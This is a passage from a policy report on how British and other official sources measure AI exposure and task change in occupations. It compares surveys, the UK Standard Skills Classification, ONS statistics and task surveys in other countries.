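Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between the 2017 and 2023–24 surveys. Almost all of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations rather than from changes within occupations. The American and German studies of earlier computers, by contrast, found large changes within occupations. The survey's questions may partly explain the British result. A secretary who used to type letters and now corrects AI drafts would still call writing essential, so the survey would record no change.

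The list of activities is also incomplete. Henseke and colleagues estimate that it covers about a third of working hours, from 17% in some occupational groups to 46% in others. For the other two-thirds, the index relies on their assumption that unlisted work is about as exposed as listed work. To test this, they checked how well the index predicted which workers use AI, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index predicted best under their assumption, scoring 0.72, compared with 0.66 if none of the unlisted work was exposed and 0.52 if all of it was.

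The sample is too small to give reliable figures for detailed occupations. If the 5,784 workers were spread evenly, each unit group would have 14, and a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. Even at the broader 3-digit level, the sample included only 18 research and development managers, an occupation that ranked anywhere from first to eleventh depending on the model.

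Henseke and colleagues also used the index to study hiring, and found earlier that adverts in exposed occupations had fallen below trend. From 2023 to mid-2025, the number of live adverts fell by about 10% for each 30-point rise in an occupation's exposure percentile, relative to less exposed occupations. Their updated analysis shows that the most exposed jobs are also the easiest to do from home, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures, which is a reason for caution about the earlier finding.

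The link disappeared when the researchers used data on new adverts and allowed demand for home-based jobs to follow its own trend. Ratings from seven of the nine models then gave estimates of a gain in adverts for exposed occupations, ratings from the other two gave estimates of a small loss, and the average estimate was not distinguishable from zero. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations also narrowed by about 2% after 2022, whichever model supplied the ratings, but it had begun to narrow before ChatGPT. Neither result shows that AI caused a change in adverts or pay.

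The survey's question about AI is separate from its questions about activities. A worker can report using AI and also call writing essential, but the answers don't show whether that worker uses AI to write.

### Compiling tasks from text

Skills England, a government agency, published version 1.0 of the SSC on 30 April 2026. The *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report* (Bachelor, Cardenas Rubio and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a common language for employers, careers advisers and training providers. Two of the report's five authors, Rosie Day and Andy Dickerson, had also worked on the crosswalk. IER, the University of Warwick research institute that led the SSC's development, lists ONS staff among the project's advisers.

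*Summary of methodology* (2026) lists four main sources for the task library: the duties in Skills England's occupational standards, the daily tasks in National Careers Service job profiles, the Graduate Futures Institute's lists of graduate responsibilities, and O\*NET. For its separate skills list, the team had also planned to use Australia's classification, which the Australian authorities withdrew in 2024.

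The team turned these lists into one library in several steps:

1. Language models rewrote statements that were too vague, too wordy or described several tasks at once, and changed American spelling to British.
2. An embedding model converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program then grouped statements with similar meanings.
3. People inspected the clusters and merged those that overlapped. The most central statement in each cluster became the task in the library.
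4. Language models extracted tasks from the official descriptions of occupations and from job adverts. The team compared these with the library to link tasks to occupations and find any that were missing.

The program measures similarity by the angle between two lists of numbers, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A higher score means a closer match, but the scores are less reliable when the text is untidy. The statement "Consult with clients about trademark issues" scored 0.78 against "Provide advice on trademarks". Without its capital letter and with a few stray spaces, it scored only 0.65. "Provide advice on trade controls", which is about something else, scored 0.67, so the program would have chosen the wrong match from the uncleaned text.

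The adverts came from a database of about 8 million UK vacancies, mostly from 2019 to 2024. According to *Appendix B* (2026), the full account of the method, the team compared the library with a sample of at most 200 adverts for each sub-unit group, chosen partly for their longer descriptions. With 1,384 sub-unit groups, the sample had at most about 277,000 adverts, or 3.5% of the database. A sample like this is useful for finding missing tasks, but not for measuring how common each task is. The team also wanted to check the classification against a large collection of CVs but found the licence too expensive.

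The finished library has 22,583 tasks, including 692 that the team added after the prototype. It links them to sub-unit groups, the 6-digit level of the British classification, which can separate surgeons from other doctors. Unlike an O\*NET task statement, a task in the library can belong to several occupations, which makes it easier to see which occupations share work. The number of occupations covered is less clear, but SSC Explorer's *Help*, a page for users of the prototype, implies 1,184, 200 fewer than the ONS's list of sub-unit groups.

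User trials revealed some gaps. A project on low-energy building led the team to add several tasks on retrofitting, and projects on vaccines and nuclear power revealed missing areas of knowledge. In another trial, the Department for Work and Pensions extracted skills from CVs and found that similar task statements could give a skill too much weight if a language model assessed them one at a time.

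### What the SSC's weights mean

Each skill in the SSC has a published weight in each occupation, which is the average of two estimates by GPT-5.4: the probability that a role in the occupation requires the skill, and the skill's importance to competence in the roles that do. The SSC's term for the probability is "frequency score", but it doesn't measure how often people use the skill.

Averaging the two estimates can give a rare skill the same weight as a common one. A skill that 5% of roles need, with an importance of 95% in those roles, has a weight of 50. So does a skill that half of roles need, with an importance of 50%. Multiplying the estimates would give about 5 and 25, which better reflects how much each skill matters across the occupation. Analysts who need that figure can calculate it from the separate estimates.

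The team first asked for a single importance score, but the same prompt gave noticeably different answers each time. Asking for two separate estimates produced more consistent scores that were also closer to a sample of independent assessments. *Appendix B* includes no figures for either improvement, and the weights are not based on a survey of workers.

The links between tasks and occupations have even less evidence behind them. The team based them on O\*NET's task lists and on the similarity between tasks and official descriptions of occupations. A language model then estimated how related each task was to the occupation, and people checked large disagreements, such as a task that O\*NET rates as important but the model rejected. None of these steps measured how often people do a task or how long it takes, so a task that belongs in the occupation can get a high relatedness score even if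 it takes ten minutes a month.

The SSC contains a kind of AI exposure estimate, but for skills instead of tasks. A language model gave each of the 3,350 skills a percentage score in four categories: developing AI, operating it, overseeing it, and "AI-augmented" skills. AI-augmented skills are those that people can perform without AI but that AI could make substantially easier, faster or better. The scores are judgements about what AI could do and don't measure whether British workers use it.

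### Tasks from Civil Service adverts

Job adverts can also supply tasks directly. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) used Claude to extract 1,542,411 tasks from 193,497 Civil Service vacancies between January 2019 and December 2024, about eight per vacancy. Claude also gave each task an exposure score from 0 to 1. Because every vacancy has its own task list, two jobs with the same title can get different scores.

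The adverts contain no data on working time, so the researchers inferred it from the order of the tasks. They assumed that each task takes 75% as much time as the one before it:

share of task t = 0.75^(t−1) / Σ_u 0.75^(u−1)

The sum covers all the tasks in the advert. With six tasks, the first gets 30% of the week and the last gets 7%. For one visa-processing job, this weighting gave an average exposure of 0.64, compared with 0.53 when all tasks had equal shares.

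Ledingham and colleagues based the assumption on conversations with hiring managers and on recruitment advice to list important tasks first. The assumption is more realistic than equal shares for some jobs, but the result depends heavily on the order in which a manager happened to list the tasks. For the lettings administrator, the true time shares give a beta of 30%. An advert that listed the five tasks in their original order, starting with property descriptions and emails, would give 67%, while one that started with viewings and damage checks and put descriptions and emails last would give 33%.

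The study classed about 18% of Civil Service jobs as highly exposed to AI and therefore open to full automation. A separate estimate of savings counted the whole salary for jobs in which highly exposed tasks take up at least 80% of working time, which came to £1.1 billion across the Civil Service. For other jobs, it counted only the salary for the time spent on such tasks, which came to £5.2 billion. Both savings figures are based on the assumption that AI could completely take over every highly exposed task, with no deduction for checking its work. They are better understood as the value of the time AI might affect than as savings the government could expect.

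The researchers also found that senior jobs were less exposed than junior ones, whereas Henseke and colleagues found the highest exposure among managers and professionals. Both findings can be right, because junior civil servants are often administrators, while many lower-skilled workers in the wider economy do physical work.

### One occupation in three sources

The table shows what an analyst could learn about lettings administrators from each of the main British options.

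| | O\*NET through the crosswalk | Skills and Employment Survey | UK SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Those of the matched American occupations | Up to 44 general activities, the same for every occupation | Those linked to the relevant sub-unit group |
| Source of ratings | American workers or experts | British workers | Language models |
| Frequency of tasks | Yes, in broad categories | No | No |
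| Time spent on tasks | No | No | No |
| Differences between administrators | No | Yes, but probably from only a few people | No |
| AI use | No | Whether the worker uses it, but not for which activities | No |

An analyst could combine two of them by using the SSC's matches to O\*NET to apply American frequency ratings to British tasks. Emails and viewings would probably get a rating. The 4,948 SSC tasks without a match would not, and those are likely to include much of the work specific to Britain, such as registering a tenant's deposit.

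## What UK official statistics record about AI and work

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts the workers in each occupation and asks businesses whether they use AI. It does not record which tasks people in an occupation do with AI or have handed over to it. Its surveys could still pick up some of the consequences, such as a fall in the number or pay of lettings administrators, if enough people respond.

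### The Labour Force Survey and its replacement

The Labour Force Survey (LFS) is the source of the UK's headline employment and unemployment rates. Each month, ONS publishes estimates covering the latest three months. It interviews each household five times, three months apart, and gives every worker an occupation code, so researchers can see whether a lettings administrator, for example, moves to another occupation or out of work within the year.

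The response rate for the Labour Force Survey (LFS) fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publication of LFS figures from October 2023 to February 2024, and the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. ONS then raised its payments to households, hired interviewers and contacted more addresses. The dataset grew from about 44,000 people in mid-2023 to 80,078 in early 2026, including some whose earlier answers ONS had carried forward.

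The response rate is still only 25.5%. People in their twenties are also more likely than others to drop out between interviews, which is a problem for anyone studying entry-level jobs. *Firmer footing*, an ONS update from July 2026, mentions work on the costs and benefits of making household surveys compulsory.

The sample is large enough for national totals but small for individual occupations. In January to March 2026 it included about 37,700 people in work. If they were spread evenly over the 412 unit groups, each group would have 91 people, and an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At the finer sub-unit level, which the UK SSC uses for its task lists, the average would be 27 people.

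ONS got 39% of its answers about employees from someone else in the household. People usually know their partner's job, but they may not know whether their partner uses AI to write emails. If ONS added questions about tasks and took answers only from the workers themselves, each unit group would have about 56 people, and the margin of error would be 13 percentage points.

ONS has been developing an online-first replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, since 2020. ONS sends its core questionnaire to 90,000 new households a quarter. The questionnaire takes a household 15 minutes on average, which leaves little room for a list of tasks. A separate "Plus" survey covers wider topics and might have more room, but it does not follow the same people over time, so it could not show how one worker's tasks had changed.

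The replacement survey failed its first readiness assessment in July 2026. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, list occupation data among the problems ONS still has to fix. The next full assessment is due in July 2027, and ONS could switch its headline figures to the new survey that November. Until then, ONS has to run two of the country's largest household surveys at once, which McKeown and Lambert say affects the quality of both. In May 2026, for example, ONS had too few telephone interviewers on the LFS. The shortage barely changed the headline rates but had a small, noticeable effect on average hours, one of the few LFS measures that might show time saved by AI.

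### Local areas, pay and hours

The Annual Population Survey combines two of the five LFS interviews with extra local samples. It reaches about 175,000 people a year, and ONS (2026) publishes a new 12-month dataset every quarter. If half are in work, as in the LFS, each unit group would have about 210 people on average, or about 18 in each of the UK's 12 nations and regions. A percentage based on 18 people has a margin of error of about 23 points. The survey can therefore show that a region has lost office jobs, but it usually can't show which occupations lost them.

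Tables on Nomis, ONS's labour market data website, include occupation but give no detail below local authority level. The local detail is also likely to get worse. ONS dropped the extra Scottish sample in 2026, and Nomis' *Update on the future of the survey* says the survey will continue with fewer resources, which will affect it gradually from September. ONS hopes to meet some of its users' needs through the Plus survey. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Progress against 2025 recommendations* found that gaps remained in these plans.

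The Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings is the best source on pay, and covers employees in most occupations once a year. It could show whether lettings administrators' pay was falling behind other people's. It leaves out the self-employed, and it records paid hours but not how people spend them. If AI let an administrator finish the week's work by Thursday, the survey would still record the same paid hours.

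In December 2025 ONS listed the earnings survey among its "at risk" outputs. It was also building a prototype dataset linking businesses to their employees' tax records, which could eventually show whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people. But ONS's published figures from those tax records are broken down by industry, age, area and pay, not occupation, so the linked data alone would not show which jobs had changed.

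### What businesses and workers report about AI

ONS's main source on AI is the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which includes questions about it every quarter. Among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Only 10% of those using AI describe their use as extensive, and 15% say that more than half their employees use it in their daily work. ONS added these two questions recently and treats the answers as early indications, partly because many large firms were unsure.

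Estimates of AI use vary widely with who answers and what the question covers.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK businesses with 10 or more employees, June 2026 | The business uses at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Senior executives of UK firms | The firm uses at least one AI technology | 71% |
| UK workers, early 2026 | They use generative AI for their job | 36% |
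| Workers in Great Britain, May to June 2026 | They use AI for work or education | 55% |

The last figure comes from another ONS survey, the Opinions and Lifestyle Survey. It is probably higher than the first partly because people use chatbots without their employer's involvement. The figure also includes people who use AI only for an evening class.

The government runs its own survey of businesses, the *AI adoption survey 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of all businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year, and that 45% of real estate firms now use it. A lettings agency counts towards the 45% whether it uses AI for one advert a month or for all its correspondence with tenants.

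The ONS business survey's closest measure of the division of work is a question about which roles AI has affected most. Of the businesses that use machine learning to process data, 41% report effects on administrative or clerical roles and 39% on data analysis roles. These categories are far broader than occupation codes, and "affected" could mean that the staff work faster, do different tasks or have left. ONS infers from the answers that AI is changing how tasks are distributed between roles, which is plausible, but the survey doesn't cover individual tasks.

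The survey also asks whether AI has changed the total number of staff. Among businesses that use AI to improve their operations, 63% report no change, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. This suggests large cuts are rare, although an agency that replaced its administrators with the same number of surveyors would also report no change. The percentages are of businesses, not workers, so they can't be converted into a number of jobs.

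The survey's sample leaves out finance and insurance, which include some of the work most exposed to AI. ONS (2026) gave this explanation in reply to a request for figures on banks and fund managers. The same request asked for figures on solicitors and accountants by size of firm, which ONS could not supply because the law forbids it to publish anything that might identify a business.

### Vacancies and job adverts

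ONS's official vacancy figures come from a survey in which businesses report only their total number of vacancies. ONS can add each business's industry from its business register, but it doesn't know which occupations the vacancies are for or how many are entry-level.

To fill part of this gap, ONS has published a dataset of online job adverts by occupation and by the minimum years of experience they ask for. A researcher could use it to see whether adverts for administrators with no experience have fallen faster than adverts for experienced ones. In a reply to a freedom of information request about graduate jobs, ONS (2026) describes the dataset as an indication of entry-level demand, not a direct measure. Some employers ask for experience that they don't insist on, and the dataset doesn't record whether the employer uses AI. ONS also confirmed in the reply that it does not track how AI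 adoption relates to graduates' employment.

### The planned account for AI

ONS aims to produce a "thematic account" for AI by March 2027, a set of figures on AI's contribution to the economy that is consistent with GDP. The current accounting rules cover software and research but have no category for AI, so spending on it is recorded under various other products. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* identifies the product categories most relevant to AI and describes difficulties such as defining AI and deciding which country owns an AI asset.

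The account will measure AI in money, which is a poor guide to how much work AI does. If a lettings administrator writes every property description with a free chatbot, ONS has no payment to record. A firm that builds its own AI tools has no purchase price to report. Even a complete account would show what the UK produces and spends, but not whether a task had moved from a person to a machine.

### The automation estimate for 2011 to 2017

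ONS did once estimate how much of each job machines could do. In March 2019 it reported that 1.5 million people in England, or 7.4% of those it analysed, were in jobs at high risk of automation in 2017. ONS used the following method:

1. It took 8,892 people from the international survey that Arntz and colleagues had used, and gave them Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities for their occupations. The survey's occupation codes were broad, so each person got several possible probabilities.
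2. It fitted a statistical model relating these probabilities to the characteristics of people's jobs, and used the model to work out which probability suited each person best.
3. It fitted a second model that predicted the result from characteristics also found in the Annual Population Survey, such as broad occupational group, education, age, sex, industry and region.
4. It applied the second model to the much larger Annual Population Survey.

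ONS adapted this method from Arntz and colleagues. It gives a much lower estimate than the 35% obtained by applying Frey and Osborne's method directly to UK data. But the third step leaves out tasks, because the Annual Population Survey doesn't record them. Two lettings administrators of the same age, sex and education in similar firms would get the same probability, even if one worked at a desk and the other spent all day at viewings.

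The second model also uses only the broadest occupational groups. ONS pooled seven years of data to publish figures for detailed occupations, but differences between the figures for occupations in the same broad group come only from who works in them and where. The number of people at high risk fell by 46,000 between 2011 and 2017, but ONS used the same 2013 probabilities throughout, so the fall reflects changes in the workforce, not in what machines could do.

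ONS has not repeated the exercise, and ONS (2019) still lists the next release as "To be announced". ONS (2023) gave two reasons for not repeating it. Official occupation codes changed in 2020, so comparing earlier and later years would need extensive checking. The estimate also depends on Frey and Osborne's data, which nobody has replicated and which become less reliable as technology changes. ONS (2024) repeated the second reason and said ONS had not yet assessed whether new analysis was feasible. In 2026, ONS referred another enquirer to its earlier replies.

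ONS was sensible to leave the old figures unchanged. It could replace the 2013 probabilities with more recent exposure scores, but it would still have no British data on tasks at the scale of the Annual Population Survey.

### The gaps the government has identified

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published in January, reviewed the evidence and listed five gaps:

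- whether AI adoption causes changes in employment or earnings, separately from wider economic conditions;
- which occupations and groups of people are most likely to lose work or to benefit;
- how many new jobs AI creates, and of what kind;
- how quickly workers can move into new or restructured roles;
- how the mix of tasks within occupations is changing as people adopt AI tools.

The lack of task data makes the other gaps harder to close, because researchers have to use exposure scores to guess which workers AI has affected. The assessment itself does this, citing an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in the US. The IMF thinks AI is more likely to help about half of these workers and more likely to take over tasks from the other half. It based this judgment on features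 of the work, such as the consequences of errors, rather than on records of what happened when people started using AI. The assessment warns that such indices have had little testing against real outcomes.

New jobs are hard to identify in the statistics because official codes change only when ONS revises the classification, as it did in 2010 and 2020. If lettings agencies began hiring people to check AI's correspondence with tenants, those workers would appear under an existing code, probably an administrative one.

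The government also plans six sets of indicators, covering AI's capabilities, its spread, the reshaping of jobs, differences between groups and places, the wider economy, and new roles. The set on the reshaping of jobs includes "evolution of task content within roles", along with exposure scores and job adverts. As of January, the government had not settled the specific measures. Exposure scores and adverts already exist, so it could easily end up using them instead of task data.

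### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up in June 2026, is now responsible for much of this. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, chairs the institute, which has absorbed the government unit that was working on AI and jobs. It produces evidence for the departments that make policy, but does not make policy itself (AI Economics Institute, 2026).

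In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) accepts that exposure estimates are not enough and that a fuller picture requires evidence on how firms actually use AI. It plans to:

- bring together existing statistics, surveys and government records, and identify what they lack;
- seek access to private data, including data on the use of AI models, and link them to public data;
- build dashboards on AI adoption and its effects for use across government;
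- support ONS's work on measuring AI.

The institute's research questions include how AI changes the tasks workers do, and how far it automates or augments them. But the prospectus does not commit the institute to a regular survey of tasks, and much of the plan depends on what others agree to share.

More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and the energy supplier EDF, have signed the UK government's voluntary *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) to share data and insights on how they use AI. The institute has also inherited an arrangement with LinkedIn for data on skills and job changes.

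Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate joint statement with the government. They agreed to "share insights about AI use and adoption throughout the UK economy", partly by building on what they already publish. The statement sets a deadline of the end of June 2026 for forming a working group, but no deadline for delivering data. It also doesn't specify which data the companies will provide, how often, or whether they will use British occupation codes.

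In *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer from 30 November, the government said that the Chancellor had announced an additional £23 million for the institute at the Budget. O\*NET's survey costs about $9.7 million a year, so this is a meaningful sum for data collection. But the answer doesn't give the number of years the money covers or the share that will pay for new data.

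### What voluntary and aggregated data can't show

Companies that volunteer are unlikely to be typical. The three that the government names are large, and a firm that had replaced half its administrators with software might prefer not to join. Twenty firms can provide detailed case studies, and perhaps early warnings, but not a national average. They can also stop sharing data if the results become embarrassing.

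The AI companies have data on far more users, but each has data only on its own product, as the AI Economics Institute acknowledges. Pooling data from all four would help, though someone who used two of their products would be counted twice unless the companies could match accounts. Pooling wouldn't fix the other limits of chat logs, such as the missing occupations.

Even when totals are accurate, they also don't show whose hours changed. Suppose a company has 200 administrators, of whom 100 use AI, and it reports that average weekly hours across all 200 have fallen by 10%. AI users' hours may have fallen by 20% while everyone else's stayed the same. But the company would report the same totals if only the non-users' hours had fallen by 20%, perhaps because their branch lost customers. To tell which happened, the institute would need records of both AI use and hours for each person.

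### A permanent tracker

In March, the Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) proposed that the ONS run a permanent "AI Transformation Tracker". The think tank argued that official surveys record whether firms use AI but do not capture well how tasks change or how intensively people use the tools. It also found that private data were skewed towards larger firms and hard to link to official statistics.

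The tracker would link measures of AI adoption with tax records and data on vacancies, productivity and wages. Following a Dutch proposal, it would regularly publish a small set of indicators on the economy, society, employment and skills, public services, and sustainability. One aim is to find roles where AI adoption is speeding up but retraining is not.

A permanent programme run by ONS would have clear advantages over a series of voluntary agreements, because it could keep its definitions the same from year to year and ONS already has legal powers to request data. The Tony Blair Institute notes, though, that ONS mostly relies on buying data and on ad hoc deals. The first version of the proposed tracker, however, would mainly combine existing sources, and the proposal's example of an employment indicator is which occupations have the fastest growth in AI exposure. It could show that lettings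 administrators' exposure had risen from 50% to 60% without any evidence that their work had changed. The think tank also calls for more extensive data collection, and whether the tracker could follow tasks would depend on that.

### What policy decisions would need

The table compares the data that four kinds of policy decision require with the nearest source available now.

| Decision | Data needed | Nearest existing source | Missing item |
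|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to retrain, and in what | Tasks that people in each occupation are handing over to AI, and the tasks they do instead | UK SSC for lists of tasks; LFS for moves between occupations | Who or what does each task, recorded more than once |
| Whether to subsidise entry-level hiring | Hires by occupation, age and experience, in firms that use AI and firms that don't | ONS dataset of job adverts by occupation and experience | Actual hires, linked to the employer's use of AI |
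| Which regions to support | AI use and changes in employment by occupation and area | Annual Population Survey | AI use, and enough people in each occupation and area |
| How to adjust employment projections | Change in the share of working time that AI takes over, and in demand for the output | LFS for employment; business survey for AI use and reported effects on headcount | Time spent on each task by people, before and after they adopt AI |

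## How other countries collect task data

Governments outside the US and the UK have built task data in three ways: Italy and Germany interview workers, Canada relies on analysts, and Australia adapted O\*NET's work activities. None of the four systems records how people and AI divide each task, but their histories give some idea of what task data cost and how hard they are to keep current.

| Country | Source of the data | Occupational detail | Updates |
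|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Interviews with 20 workers per occupation | About 800 occupations | Editions in 2007 and 2012–13, and a third in stages since 2023 |
| Germany | Telephone interviews with about 20,000 workers | Up to 1,300 occupation codes, with few people in most | Eight surveys since 1979 |
| Canada | Ratings by government analysts | About 900 occupations | Periodic releases |
| Australia | O\*NET's detailed work activities | About 600 occupations at launch | Withdrawn in early 2024 |

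### Italy's survey of occupations

Italy has come closest to copying O\*NET. Its statistics office, Istat, first ran a sample survey of occupations in 2007 with ISFOL, a public research institute now called INAPP. The labour ministry paid for it, according to Istat's *Survey on occupations*. The survey uses O\*NET's scheme of tasks, skills, knowledge and working conditions, but workers provide all the ratings, including the skill ratings that analysts provide for O\*NET.

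The 2012–13 edition covered 797 occupations, all those in the Italian classification except three military ones. Interviewers met 20 workers in each occupation, about 16,000 in all, and asked them more than 250 questions (Istat, *Le professioni in tempo di crisi*, 2014). With 20 workers per occupation, an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the survey can describe an occupation only roughly.

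INAPP's *Nota metodologica Indagine campionaria sulle professioni* (2023) sets out how the survey finds workers in private firms:

1. Staff draw 120 firms from the national business register, in industries likely to employ the occupation. They spread these across regions and firm sizes.
2. A call centre starts with 20 of the firms and has five reserve lists of 20.
3. Each firm that agrees to take part names up to five workers in the occupation.
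4. The call centre picks one name at random and asks that worker for an interview.

The reserve lists allow for five failed attempts for every interview. With one worker per firm, 20 answers come from about 20 workplaces, whereas O\*NET may take up to eight workers in one occupation from the same workplace. But the worker is drawn at random only from the names the firm puts forward, so a manager with 30 lettings administrators could easily name the five most experienced.

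For professions with a compulsory register, the survey takes names directly from it, so no employer has to agree. This works better than O\*NET's method for some occupations that are hard to reach through firms, because everyone on the register is at least qualified to practise.

The next interviews took place ten years later, in 2023, when INAPP covered 250 of what were by then 810 occupations in the first of three planned waves. INAPP's *Capitolato tecnico* (2022), the specification for the fieldwork contractor, gave priority to new occupations and to those that technology or environmental policy had changed most. It planned for about 450 questions and an average interview of 100 minutes, mostly during working hours, so employers who agreed gave up paid staff time.

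According to INAPP's *Occupations Sample Survey (OSS)*, the database gives the survey year for each occupation. The year matters because the first wave left 560 occupations with no new interviews. A researcher comparing an occupation surveyed in 2013 with one surveyed in 2023 could mistake ten years of technological change for a difference between the two jobs. In a letter to workers selected for interview, INAPP (2025) says the current fieldwork runs from July 2025 to July 2027, so some answers could be 14 years old before new ones replace them.

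INAPP partly fills the gap with quicker sources. Sestili (2025), in *Professioni*, lists a survey of employers every three years on the knowledge and skills their staff lack, and yearly studies to identify new and altered tasks in two sectors. Of these, the sector studies come closest to recording how work is changing, but with only two sectors covered each year, most of the economy goes a long time without being studied.

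### Germany's survey of individual workers

Germany surveys a random sample of its whole workforce and asks individuals what they do, rather than trying to interview a fixed number of people in each occupation. BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, and BAuA, the federal institute for health and safety at work, run the survey.

van Berk, Hall and Rohrbach-Schmidt (2026), in *BIBB/BAuA-Erwerbstätigenbefragung 2024*, describe the eighth and latest round. Interviewers telephoned 20,006 people who worked at least ten hours a week and asked about 17 activities, as well as computer skills and AI use. The median interview took 41 minutes. Because each record describes one person, the survey can show differences within an occupation, as Britain's Skills and Employment Survey does.

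Repeating the survey also makes it possible to separate changes within occupations from changes in which occupations people have. The share of all workers who do an activity is:

P = Σ_o (n_o × p_o)

Here n_o is occupation o's share of employment, and p_o is the share of its workers who do the activity. We can calculate n_o from headcounts, but updating p_o requires a new survey.

Suppose 60% of a workforce are lettings administrators and 40% are surveyors, and that 80% of the administrators and 30% of the surveyors draft letters. Then 60% of all workers draft letters. Six years later, the workforce is half administrators and half surveyors, and only 60% of the administrators still draft letters, while the surveyors' share is unchanged, so the overall share is 45%. An analyst with new headcounts but old task data would calculate 55% and miss two-thirds of the fall. The German evidence that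 Autor cited on changes within occupations came from earlier rounds of this survey.

The drawback is that the survey has few respondents per occupation. Coders sort them into up to 1,300 occupations, an average of about 15 people each, though common occupations have many more and rare ones may have none. The standard file for researchers gives only broader groups, so anyone who needs the detailed codes has to visit BIBB or send it their calculations to run.

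Only 7.1% of the eligible sample took part in 2024, and those who did were unusually well educated. The table compares them with the microcensus, a much larger official survey.

| Highest vocational qualification | Microcensus 2023 | Respondents before weighting | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Degree | 26.6% | 45.5% | 33.3% |

Some of the gap may arise because the two surveys record qualifications differently. But if graduates use AI more than other workers, as seems likely, the weighted figures will still overstate AI use across the workforce.

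Respondents also left things out of their answers. About 40% of those whose highest qualification was an advanced vocational one said they had no earlier training, although such courses normally require it. Interviewers called back and reached 419 of them, and 418 did have an earlier qualification. People who forget to mention years of training could easily forget a task they do once a month, or one that software now does for them.

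Each round interviews different people, so the survey can't show how one worker's tasks change over time. BAuA planned to link the latest answers to official employment histories, so that researchers could check whether people who did certain activities in 2024 later lost their jobs or changed occupation. The link still wouldn't show how those people's activities had changed.

### Canada's analysts and Australia's adapted list

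For Canada's Occupational and Skills Information System (OaSIS), analysts at the federal employment department rate the skills, abilities, knowledge and work activities in about 900 occupations, on scales similar to O\*NET's. The system uses neither kind of survey. It builds on the national occupational classification, which lists each occupation's main duties.

Using analysts' ratings avoids the problem of falling response rates, and a department can revise a rating without waiting for years of fieldwork. But, as with O\*NET's analyst ratings, a rating is out of date if the information behind it is, and a single profile for each occupation doesn't show how workers in that occupation differ.

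Australia's Skills Classification, launched in 2021, took its specialist tasks from O\*NET's detailed work activities and assigned them to Australian occupations. This let the government describe hundreds of occupations without a large survey of workers. Three years later Jobs and Skills Australia, the agency then responsible for the classification, withdrew it and planned to replace it with a National Skills Taxonomy.

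According to the *Summary of methodology* for the UK SSC, the agency's stated reason was that the classification connected poorly with education. The agency did not cite the American origin of the tasks. However, when the SSC's developers lost access to the Australian list, they decided to do without it because they already had the O\*NET activities it came from. The adapted version apparently added too little about Australian work to be worth recovering for their purposes.

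### Comparing countries with ESCO and the ILO index

Two systems cover many countries. ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations, first appeared in 2017. It describes each occupation in the languages of the EU, so an employer in one country can understand the experience of a job seeker from another. Its top four levels of occupations come from the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), so researchers can link ESCO to employment figures from any country that uses ISCO codes.

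ESCO describes skills in detail but gives little information about how much they matter. The review for the Skills and Productivity Board counted about 13,500 items in ESCO's lists of skills and knowledge, each of which is either "essential" or "optional" for an occupation. There are no ratings in between, and no scores for broader groups of skills. A researcher could count the essential skills in each group, but the result would depend on how finely the compilers had divided that group. For example, an occupation with twelve essential information skills and four essential computing skills wouldn't necessarily depend three times as much on information as on computers.

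The European profiles also can't show differences between countries, because ESCO lists the same essential skills for a lettings administrator in Portugal as for one in Finland. Other comparisons, such as the OECD's Skills for Jobs programme, have a similar limitation. The programme estimates skill shortages by combining each country's labour market data with O\*NET's American skill ratings.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that maintains ISCO, has used task descriptions to build an index of exposure to generative AI. For the first version, in 2023, it used GPT-4 to score the short task lists that ISCO gives for each of its 436 occupations. For the 2025 revision, about 1,640 workers in Poland rated how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, which the ILO drew from nearly 30,000 in Poland's more detailed classification. International experts then discussed the scores,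 and the ILO used the results to guide a language model in scoring the ISCO tasks.

The workers' ratings give the revised index a firmer basis than GPT-4's ratings alone. But they are still opinions about what AI could do, they come from people in a single country, and a model extended them to the rest of the tasks.

The ILO estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, ranging from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. Each occupation has the same score everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of occupations. A bookkeeper who keeps paper ledgers in one country gets the same score as one who uses accounting software in another. The index is useful for estimating where exposed occupations are concentrated, but not for comparing how people in different countries do the same job.

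### Cost, upkeep and ownership

Surveying workers may be cheaper than governments assume. The contract for Italy's 2023 survey wave was worth €481,967 before tax, according to INAPP's *Servizi per la realizzazione della terza edizione dell'indagine campionaria sulle professioni* (2022). That is about €96 for each of the 5,000 planned interviews, or €1,900 per occupation. By comparison, O\*NET's survey costs about $97,000 per occupation in a year when it completes 100 occupations.

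The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Italian contract doesn't cover the work of INAPP's own staff and O\*NET collects more responses for many occupations. But even at three times the contract price, interviewing 20 people in each of the 810 Italian occupations would cost about €4.7 million, less than O\*NET's survey costs in a year.
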